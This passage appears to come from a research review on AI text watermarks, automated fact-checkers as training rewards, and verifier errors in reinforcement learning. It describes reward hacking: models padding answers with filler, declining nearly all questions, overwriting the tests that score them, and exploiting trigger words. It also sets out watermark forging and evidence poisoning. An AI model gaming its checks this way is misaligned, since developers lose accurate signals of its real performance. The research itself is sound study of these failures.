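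Detection also depends on how the text is rewritten. Replacing 30% of the eligible words with synonyms left VOW and several other watermarks detectable more than 85% of the time, given enough text. Paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 or GPT-5.6 changes far more of the word sequences the scores depend on. In WaterPark, translation reduced the catch rate for SynthID-Text to 23.2%, and a single paraphrase by ChatGPT reduced the catch rates for all ten watermarks to below 30%.

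These removal rates are much higher than the 10% in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, partly because *Sandcastles* counted only texts whose quality human reviewers accepted. Tamim and Khan kept any paraphrase with an embedding similarity of at least 0.75. Wang and colleagues checked whether humanizers preserved names and numbers, but neither Tamim and Khan nor Luan and colleagues made a similar check.

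Anthropic says that replacing every word removes Claude's watermark, and that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. This is fair only if a person did the rewriting, and the same applies to other provenance monitors.

### False attribution and forgery

A watermark detector can also flag text that the watermarked model had no part in writing. Tamim and Khan ran human-written texts through a small AI paraphraser that adds no watermark, and the SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of the 184 results (5.4%). Calling these texts AI-generated would be partly right, since an AI had reworded them, but attributing them to the watermarked model would be wrong. The detectors for the study's two other watermarks flagged none of 237 similar texts.

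The 5.4% rate is far above VOW's six in a million, probably because the fixed threshold was low and the texts were short. A detector used as evidence against someone needs a much stricter threshold, but it would then miss more short texts. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes that audits under Article 50 set separate limits for false attribution and false exclusion, so that a provider can't lower one rate by quietly raising the other.

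Other false attributions could happen even if the detector worked correctly. If a company trains a new model on the output of a watermarked model, the new model can pick up traces of the watermark. Somebody could also forge the watermark, for example to make a rival's human-written article look machine-written.

Luan and colleagues show how a writer can forge a watermark with access to a detector that reveals whether any given word is green in its context. At each position, the writer takes the more likely of two candidate words if it is green, and otherwise tries the other. At least one of the two is green three-quarters of the time, as in the one-round tournament. They built 1,000 texts this way without the key, and all of them passed VOW's detector. Texts built by the same method passed the detectors of two older watermarks 100% and 90% of the time.

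This gives companies a reason to restrict their detectors. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't test a text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic currently offers detection only to selected groups, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organizations. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* likewise describes a phased release that starts with researchers.

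When access to the detector is restricted, people accused of using AI may have to take the provider's word for the result. VOW tries to fix this with cryptography. The person checking a text sends disguised pieces of it to the provider, which returns their scores along with a proof that it used the right key. The provider never sees the text, and anyone who later receives the text and the records can check the result. But the disguise that protects honest users' privacy also prevents the provider from noticing when someone is probing the detector to forge a watermark.

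### Careless users and unmarked models

Watermarks are most useful against people who paste an AI's answer without changing it. Schnell's hypothetical detector checked 10,000 essays, 100 of them written by an AI, and made 95 correct flags and 495 wrong ones. Suppose that 60 of the 100 AI essays carry a detectable watermark and that a watermark detector has a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. It would make 60 correct flags and probably no wrong ones. It would miss 40 AI essays instead of five, but a flag would be much better grounds for asking the student a question.

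The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence than a flag. If an AI wrote half the essays and the detector flagged 60% of those, 29% of the unflagged essays would be AI-written.

Some of the misses would be paraphrased essays, and others would come from models that never added a mark. A watermark requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge. With an open-weight model, that can be anyone who downloads it. SynthID-Text is in the software that picks the words, not in the model's weights, so a user can run the same weights with ordinary software and get unmarked text. This is much easier than the attack in *Watermarks in the Sand*, which assumes that the attacker has no unmarked model of similar quality.

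A developer can train a watermark into the weights instead. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) does this with eight mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. The developer trains a few secretly chosen experts to favor certain words. To check a text, the developer runs it through its own copy of the model to find where those experts would have been active, then counts the favored words that follow.

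At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method caught 92.5% of marked texts on average and lowered the models' accuracy on benchmarks by 0.4%. It still caught 60–66% after 1,000 steps of further training, and about 80% for a new model trained to imitate the marked one. But the developer has to choose to add the mark before releasing the weights, and the method does nothing about unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

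## Checking facts, and training against a fact-checker

Finding the outdated number in Copilot's NATO answer requires a defect monitor, in this case a fact-checker. Training a model against a fact-checker might help, because correcting errors raises the model's score. But a model can also raise its score by saying less, padding its answers with easy true statements, or making claims the checker can't judge.

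### From a text to a score

Most automated fact-checkers for long answers split the text into claims, search for evidence on each one, judge the claim against that evidence, and combine the verdicts into a score. For public statements, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pipeline that starts by picking out the claims worth checking and ends with a written justification.

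The sentence "NATO was founded in 1949, has its headquarters in Brussels and has 30 members" contains three claims, and the first two are true. The splitting step can drop a claim, and if that claim is false, no later step can catch it. The step can also invent a claim or separate one from its context, and nobody can check "it has 30 members" without knowing what "it" is. VeriScore, the checker used in most of the experiments below, tries to extract only claims that evidence could settle. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran it twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims less than half the time. Two of the researchers also examined 300 extracted claims by hand and judged that 24 weren't claims.

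VeriScore checks each claim against ten web search results. The search may find nothing useful, or it may find a page that is wrong or out of date, like the CBC story that Copilot cited. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims from AI-written biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Many of the others may well be true, because a Wikipedia article leaves out most of what people have written about its subject.

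The judging step usually has three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or isn't enough to decide. VeriScore treats undecided claims as unsupported, which causes false alarms on true but obscure claims. A checker that accepted undecided claims would instead miss obscure false ones. Among the hand-checked claims on which the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of its flags were false alarms.

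A checker can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, as Liu and colleagues accidentally show. They write that a good system, given the claim that the Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in France, should find sources showing that buildings such as Tour First now surpass it. The claim is false because the Millau Viaduct is taller, but Tour First is about 100 meters shorter than the Eiffel Tower. *Veri-R1* (2025) addresses this problem by training a claim checker with RL and rewarding it for finding the right evidence as well as the right verdict. With only three possible verdicts, a checker that guesses will often be right by chance.

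The last step turns the verdicts into a score. Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, P = S/T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total. An answer with seven true claims out of ten scores 0.7, and an answer with three trivial true claims scores 1. Factual recall is meant to correct for this by measuring how much of what belongs in the answer is there. But nobody has a complete list of what belongs in the answer to an open question, so VeriScore compares S with a fixed number K, the median number of claims in answers to similar questions:

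R = min(1, S/K) and F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

If K is 10, the longer answer has a recall of 0.7 and an F1 of 0.7, while the trivial one has a recall of 0.3 and an F1 of 0.46. F1 correctly ranks the longer answer higher, but K depends on which models' answers went into the median. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool of models could shift F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Recall also counts every supported claim, relevant or not, so ten true statements about Belgian beer would get a perfect score as an answer to a question about NATO.

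### What happens when precision is the reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran into both problems when they used VeriScore as a training reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026). They wanted to reduce hallucinations (plausible statements that are false or unsupported), which are more common in models trained to reason at length. On six sets of questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without that training.

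They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and first trained it to imitate the most accurate of its own sampled answers. Then they used RL on about 4,000 synthetic questions. VeriScore normally takes two minutes per answer, which is too slow for RL, so they rebuilt it to run in under five seconds. The reward for a properly formatted answer had up to three parts:

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

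The first part is precision with a small adjustment. The second, weighted by λ, rewards detail, and the third, weighted by μ, is meant to keep the answer relevant. The results below are averaged over the six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, which was not used in training, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
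|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision gave the worst answers. Rewarding detail as well as precision raised both measures, but the model did this by adding general statements that were true and had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, offered to explain immigration law instead, and gave a long list of correct facts about it. Adding a relevance term to the reward lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with rewarding precision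 alone, and brought the win rate back above 50%.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also warn that a model can raise its precision by writing much shorter answers. That didn't happen in the precision-only run, where the number of supported claims went up. The "+ 1" in the reward may be part of the reason, because it lowers the score of a short answer more than that of a long one. An answer with three supported claims out of three scores 0.75, while one with 30 out of 30 scores 0.97.

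Their preferred version, with precision and relevance, halved the number of unsupported claims and still produced more supported ones. This is what repair should look like, but no human checked the answers, and the evaluation used the same method of extracting claims and searching the web as the training reward, though with different language models. If the trained model had learned to exploit a weakness in that method, the evaluation would probably have the same weakness.

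### An independent attempt to reproduce the gains

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method and four others, and none reproduced in full. They then trained the same Llama model with each method and compared the results on common tests. No method substantially improved on the original model. The method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had the only significant gain that wasn't an artifact of very short answers. That gain was 0.017 in F1 on biographies, after a filter had removed irrelevant claims.

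That result is disappointing but only weak evidence against this method in particular, because the rerun used 400 training steps instead of about 3,700 and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general questions. These gains are roughly a tenth of the published ones, in line with the shorter training.

The rerun is more informative about the reward itself. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which Amatya and colleagues call filler, because the relevance term contributed little to the total. They describe this as reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. But their figures don't show that training made filler more common. The relevance filter removed an average of 1.1 supported claims from each of the trained model's biographies and 1.4 from each of the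 original model's. On general questions, it removed 4.4 from the trained model's answers and 4.0 from the original's. The reward made it possible to score higher by adding filler, but the model had not learned to do this much after 400 steps. The filter also overstates the amount of filler. Among the removed claims on which the human annotators agreed, it was right about only 55%.

### All or nothing

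*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A checker compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Because there is no partial credit, a model can't raise its reward by adding true but irrelevant claims.

This reward creates a strong incentive to be brief. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, and the checker catches every false one. An answer with three claims then earns the reward 73% of the time, an answer with ten claims earns it only 35% of the time, and an answer with no claims always earns it. The KL penalty keeps the model from avoiding claims altogether. When the researchers weakened the penalty, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers.

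With a suitable penalty, training reduced the average number of claims in biographies written by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so each biography had about 16 fewer incorrect claims. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to general requests, went from 54.7 to 53.9. Training the same model with VeriScore as the reward lowered that score to 42.2.

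On short factual questions, the model learned to answer "I don't know." It declined 55% of the questions in the PopQA dataset, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. So training made it better at identifying which of its answers were likely to be wrong, but didn't teach it new facts.

Rewarding a model for declining to answer can make it decline almost every question. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reran, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is more than declining earns only when p is above two-thirds. Four of their five training runs ended with the model declining at least 97% of questions.

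On 500 hard questions, the released version of KnowRL declined to answer 93%, compared with 10% for the model it was trained from. Accuracy on the questions answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the number of right answers fell from nine to two, and the number of wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33. Declining is reasonable for a model that is nearly always wrong, but the accuracy figure is misleading because it suggests that the model knows more than before.

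### Rewards based on what the model already knows

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents KLCF, a method meant to make a model say more of what it knows and less of what it doesn't. KLCF does its fact-checking before RL begins. For each question, it samples eight answers from the original model, checks their claims against Wikipedia, and turns the supported ones into a checklist. It also uses the supported and refuted claims to train a small truthfulness model, which estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up. During RL, an answer earns points for covering the checklist correctly and for making claims that the truthfulness model rates highly.

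The two parts pull in opposite directions. These results are for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions based on Wikipedia articles:

| Reward | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 |
| Both | 0.681 | 0.552 |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the highest precision, but recall fell by almost half. Training with both rewards improved precision less but kept the content. On another set of questions, an AI judge preferred the answers of the model trained with both rewards to the original model's 94.6% of the time, compared with 36.8% for the model trained for truthfulness alone.

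Skipping the web search makes the reward about five times faster than VeriScore. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward built from the original model's knowledge could reinforce that model's mistakes, although checking against Wikipedia should remove some of them. A truthfulness model that never looks anything up may also rate false claims as true because they sound plausible. Precision also rose in the final tests, which did use retrieved evidence, so the trained model can't have relied mainly on exploiting flaws in its reward.

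The same conflict appears when the reward favors coverage. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on rubrics, which list the points a good answer should cover. Models trained to cover as many points as possible wrote long answers that judges disliked. When the reward also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, the win rate against the original model rose from 10.6% to 68.0% on one set of medical questions and from 22.1% to 74.1% on another, with similar coverage.

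### Marking doubtful steps before answering

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes calibration-aware generation, a training method that uses no RL. A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers. VeriScore checks each step, and the researchers label it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then edits the final answer so that it uses only the reliable steps and adds nothing new. The model learns to imitate the labeled reasoning and the edited answer, so that it can mark its own doubtful steps and leave them out of its answers.

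In a check of 1,000 edited answers, the editing had raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer. When the researchers switched some labels from unreliable to reliable, the trained model's answers got longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter.

Luo and colleagues compared their method with RL on the VeriScore reward and RL on the binary reward, using VeriScore's F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. For Qwen3-8B, the original model scored 65.6, the two RL methods scored 65.2 and 65.8, and the new method scored 69.1. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores in the same order were 61.5, 68.0, 68.1 and 71.8. The binary reward's large benefit on Qwen3-8B in the earlier experiment nearly disappears here. A likely reason is that F1 gives no credit for removing false claims if the answer also loses too many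 supported ones.

This method puts less optimization pressure on the checker than RL does. The model copies a fixed set of edited answers rather than trying thousands of variations to see which score best, so it has fewer chances to discover what VeriScore misses. But both the edits and the final scores depend on VeriScore. If VeriScore wrongly rejects an obscure but true claim, the model learns to leave it out, and the evaluation won't count the omission as an error.

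### Where the false claims went

A higher precision score can mean that a model replaced or removed its false claims, that it now makes few claims of any kind, or that it moved the false ones to parts of its output that the checker doesn't cover. Counting supported and unsupported claims separately helps distinguish these cases. The rows below come from different models and questions, so only the change within each row is meaningful. FactAlign and FAITH are two more methods from the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues.

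| Training | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| FactAlign, the developers' released model | 30.5 → 32.4 | 14.7 → 12.0 |
| Precision and relevance reward | 23.5 → 29.0 | 22.1 → 10.8 |
| Binary reward, biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 |
| FAITH, rerun, biographies | 12.0 → 0.4 | 15.6 → 0.2 |

FactAlign is the clearest case of repair, though the improvement was modest. After training, the answers contained about as many claims as before, and more of them were supported. The improvement was about the same size when Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with a collection of Wikipedia articles, so it didn't depend on one source of evidence. When they retrained a smaller model with this method but left out some of the original training data, its score fell.

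The binary reward only partly fixed the errors, because the model mostly deleted false claims instead of correcting them. The extreme case is FAITH, which trains on short answers to quiz-like questions and shortened the average biography from 274 words to three. It had the highest precision on biographies of any method compared.

Evasion is the hardest outcome to measure. Suppose a biography falsely states that a chemist won a Nobel Prize in 1998, and training changes this to "she received some of the highest honors in her field". If she received none, the new sentence is still false, but it is much harder to check, and the splitter may not extract it. The binary reward has a similar weakness, because it passes anything that the retrieved pages don't contradict. Chen, Asai and colleagues gathered those pages in advance by searching for the content of a reference answer, so the pages may not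 contradict a false claim about something else.

Their results suggest that the model made little use of this weakness. In the evaluation, a claim counted as correct only if the evidence supported it, so moving to obscure falsehoods would not have reduced the number of incorrect claims from 21 to 5. However, the researchers noticed that the model trained with VeriScore as its reward tended to replace details with superficial, high-level descriptions. These descriptions were mostly true, so they made the answers worse without hiding an error. But nobody in these experiments read whole answers to look for false statements that the splitter had skipped. The annotators in the reproduction checked only claims that VeriScore had extracted.

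### When the evidence is wrong

A model in training controls the wording of its claims but usually not the evidence, while outsiders can sometimes influence both. Liu and colleagues collected 53 published attacks on automated fact-checkers, of which 38 change or invent claims and 13 tamper with the evidence. Some harmless-looking changes of wording make evidence harder to find. In one experiment in their survey, a search system found 90% of the relevant documents for the original claims but 72.2% when the claims were restated in casual language. A checker that misses the right document may reject a true claim or fail to refute a false one.

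Bad evidence is more serious because it can affect many claims at once. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) used a language model to write fluent false evidence, then added it to the collections from which two fact-checkers retrieved their training evidence. The false sentences made up 3.1% of one collection and 7.4% of the other, but the search returned them disproportionately often because they were on topic. In the worst case, they made up 35.2% of the search results.

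The attack lowered the checker's average F1 by about 7% on the task with three possible verdicts. On the task with six, from "pants on fire" to "true", average F1 fell by about half, from roughly 0.27 to 0.14. The six-verdict checker was already poor before the attack, and afterward it did no better than guessing.

Qazi and colleagues contaminated only the training evidence and tested the checkers on clean evidence, so these numbers don't measure how a false page affects a fact-checker already in use. The false sentences always argued against the correct verdict, so the checkers may have learned to distrust good evidence. Contamination during use could do more or less harm.

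Their defense, GLAD, retrieves 20 sentences for each claim and discards the ten whose meaning and vocabulary differ most from the rest. GLAD removed 70–86% of the false sentences, and on the six-verdict task it recovered 73–80% of the lost performance. It had almost no effect on accuracy when the evidence was clean. An older defense, RAGDefender, had reportedly detected 94% of the clumsier false passages in earlier attacks, but it caught only 27–38% of the false sentences in this test. GLAD's detection rate could also fall against new attacks, since the attacker in this test knew nothing about it.

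GLAD also assumes that most of the retrieved evidence is sound. That is often reasonable, but it can fail even without an attacker. Shortly after Sweden joined NATO in 2024, most web pages that gave the number of members would still have given an older figure. A filter that removes whatever disagrees with the majority could have removed the few up-to-date pages.

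## Tests, proof checkers and AI judges as training rewards

A fact-checker has to find its own evidence, and it may find none or a page that is wrong. In math and programming, developers can often supply the evidence in advance, as an answer key or a set of tests. Training a model on the results of checking its answers against such evidence is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and most open reasoning models now rely on it.

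RLVR usually uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the reward for each answer, 1 or 0, with those for a whole group of answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the verifier accepts two answers out of eight. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. A negative advantage makes an answer less likely. If the verifier accepts all eight or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

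Wrong answers that the verifier accepts get the same +1.7 reward as correct ones, so what the model learns depends on what the verifier checks, which is usually narrower than what the developer wants.

| Verifier | What it checks | A defect it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | whether the final answer matches the key | invalid reasoning that ends at the right answer |
| Test suite | the program's behavior on the supplied tests | a failure on any other input |
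| Proof checker | whether the proof establishes a formal statement | a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem |
| AI judge with a rubric | whether each listed criterion seems to be met | anything the judge misreads or the rubric leaves out |

### Which way verifiers err

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. Answer checkers' errors are mostly false alarms, such as rejecting "0.5" when the key has "1/2". At least 99% of the math answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86–93% of correct math answers on average, and 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions. Settings matter a lot, since four configurations of common math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000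 or larger.

Test suites tend to miss defects because they try a program on only a few inputs. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. In the same study, an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for only $3.60. But when a language model wrote the new tests, 61.9% of them were defective and raised false alarms by rejecting the reference solution.

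AI judges mostly lean toward accepting answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some judges approve a response that consists of a single punctuation mark. Across a set of such empty responses, Llama-3-70B approved an average of 80.6% and OpenAI's o1 approved 6.0%, though both models are now old.

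Using several judges helps less when they make similar mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, the mistakes of nine leading judges overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones. This matches the case in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model where the same disguise works on both monitors.

### Random errors and exploitable misses

How often a verifier errs is a poor guide to what it does to training. Suppose its errors are random, so that nothing about a particular answer makes an error more likely. If it accepts a share m of wrong answers and rejects a share f of right ones, a right answer earns 1 − f on average and a wrong one earns m. The difference between them is

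J = 1 − m − f.

When J is positive, right answers get higher rewards on average, and the model should learn in the right direction but more slowly. At J = 0, the reward does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and below 0, the model learns to give wrong answers. J is about 0.50 for the MATH-500 judge and about 0.90 for the rule-based checker.

In one experiment, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% after training with correct rewards.

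That result probably makes noise look more harmless than it is. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, and in another study, flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Qwen models also improve on MATH-500 for reasons that have little to do with the reward. Another Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. One explanation is that its training data included the problems, since it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of the text. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

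A verifier's errors are much more dangerous when the model can trigger them. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a verifier that worked properly except that it accepted any answer containing a certain word. The model ended at 0.6% accuracy because adding the word was easier than doing the arithmetic. With a clean verifier, it reached 85.6%.

Other triggers did less damage. One that the model found harder to exploit left accuracy at 64.3%, and the model never exploited another that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger before training, multiplied by the extra reward it brought. A verifier with a very low miss rate at the start can therefore still ruin a training run, because training makes the one kind of answer it misjudges more common.

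This also happens with flaws that nobody planted. A model trained against one AI judge began 94% of its answers with the same stock phrase, which the judge tended to reward. With another judge, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers.

Whether a model learns to cheat depends partly on its earlier training. Khalifa and colleagues let eight models overwrite the tests that scored them, and two learned to do it. They then gave six models the same opportunity after training them on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which overwrote the tests. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

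Some systematic errors can't be exploited. If an answer key is wrong about one question, the model can learn that wrong answer but can't use it on other questions. Such errors reduced accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. In another study, incomplete test suites accepted some wrong programs, which raised the training reward, but they didn't do so more often over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

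Models can also learn to avoid false alarms. When a checker rejected correct answers written in English, a model started answering in Chinese. The English answers had no defect to fix or hide, so the switch was neither repair nor evasion.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) describe reward hacking using the probability p that the verifier accepts an answer and the "hacked share" q, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so the probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q).

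Suppose training raises the acceptance rate, p, from 0.5 to 0.7, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q, rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Accepted correct answers then fall from 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of all answers to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and accepted wrong answers rise from 0.05 to 0.35. A developer who sees only the acceptance rate would see a 20-point improvement.

Write p′ and q′ for how fast p and q are changing. The probability of a correct answer changes at the rate (1 − q)p′ − pq′, so it falls whenever

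pq′ > (1 − q)p′.

The right side is the gain in correctness from higher acceptance, and the left side is the loss as the share of wrong answers grows. At the start of the example, correctness falls if q rises more than 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as fast as p. By the end, it falls if q rises more than 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 times as fast. The same growth in hacking does more harm later in training because higher acceptance then adds less to correctness and a growing share of wrong answers takes more away.

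The hacked share of accepted answers can rise without correctness falling. Suppose a model is trained equally on two prompts. On the first, it is right half the time, and the verifier accepts only the correct answers. On the second, it is never right, but the verifier accepts 2% of its answers. If training raises acceptance to 100% on both prompts in the same way, with only correct answers accepted on the first and only wrong ones on the second, the hacked share rises from about 4% to 50%, while correctness doubles from 25% to 50%.

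To explain what makes q grow, Moya and colleagues consider three directions in which training could move the model's weights. Let g be the direction that makes correct answers more likely, h the one for accepted wrong answers and n the one for rejected answers. The hacked share grows exactly when

(h − g)·(g − n) + q|h − g|² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. If it is negative, learning the task properly works against hacking. The second term is never negative and grows with q, because hacks that are already common contribute more to each update. If the first term were −1 and |h − g|² were 4, hacking would shrink when the hacked share was below 25% and grow when it was above 25%. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and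 fell throughout when q started at 0.5.

This seems to conflict with the formula for the KL penalty, under which honest solutions and tricks keep their original ratio on each prompt. But that formula describes the ideal end point of training. Real training takes small steps with one set of weights for all prompts, so an update for one prompt also changes the answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this effect in a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted the right product and one wrong answer for each problem, and the experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

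When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer on each problem, the hacked share fell from about 13% to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the hacked share ended at 16% on average and accuracy at 84%. The verifier's miss rate was the same in both cases. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, while rejecting it has the opposite effect, so a mistake that works on only one problem tends to die out. When each problem had its own weights, the number of problems sharing a mistake no longer mattered.

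The average was 16%, but individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With larger training steps, the hacked share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. This model is too small to show how large the effect would be in a real one. But the mechanism may explain why reversed rewards on 40% of questions did so little harm while one magic word ruined a model. The word works on every question, unlike a wrong answer, which is useless on the next one.

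The choice of which errors to fix in a verifier also matters. Li and colleagues compared two sets of fixes that removed equally many errors, and true accuracy differed by up to 38 points. The more useful fixes targeted mistakes that the model already made on many prompts. Before training, a developer could look for these mistakes by sampling the model's answers that the verifier accepts and checking which errors recur.

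### What the training record can't show

Moya and colleagues proved that it isn't possible in general to detect hacking from a log of the training run, even if the log includes every prompt, answer, verdict and weight update.

Imagine two worlds with the same model and the same verifier, one where every answer the verifier accepts is correct and one where half of them are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, which are identical in both worlds, so the logs have the same statistical distribution, and an alarm based on the log alone must go off equally often in both. If the verifier accepts 70% of answers, the log is equally consistent with 70% of answers being correct and with 35%.

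Even if we know that some answers are hacks, the log doesn't show which ones. No correction based only on the log, including a KL penalty, can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. The same log could come from a world where the answers that the correction makes less frequent are the correct ones.

The proof covers monitors whose only information about correctness comes from the verifier's verdicts. A programmer who reads the log and notices code written to recognize the test inputs is using outside knowledge, and so is an AI monitor that can do some arithmetic. Detectors that read a model's internal activity also need outside information about which activity goes with wrong answers.

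An audit provides this knowledge directly by checking whether accepted answers are correct. Suppose a developer audits 200 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds that 100 are wrong. The estimate of q is then 50%, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 57%. If p is 0.7, correctness is between about 30% and 40%, so the developer can tell that it has dropped from 45%.

Audits can also guide training. Moya and colleagues update the weights to make audited hacks less likely, after removing the part of the update that would change the overall acceptance rate. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so any probability this correction takes from hacks must go to correct answers.

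They tried this on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a right ending. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter of them were.

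Those numbers are impressive, but the setup was favorable. There was one obvious hack, so the audited examples represented the others well, and every audit gave the right label. In practice, an audit of a long program or medical answer can be expensive and can be wrong. Egashira and colleagues found that even occasional access to a perfect verifier may not be enough. Using it every ten steps made some permanent plateaus temporary, but preventing a collapse required using it every other step, and the model kept producing the trigger.

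### AI judges that follow a rubric

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no answer key. A developer can instead write a rubric with weighted criteria and ask an AI judge which ones an answer meets. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the judge finds that the answer meets the first and third, the reward is 7/10.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts on medical criteria were misses, compared with 4.8% for the strong judge. A panel of three better models not used in training then rechecked the criteria that the judges had credited as satisfied. The researchers measured how many of the newly credited criteria all three panel members rejected.

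| Judge used for training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

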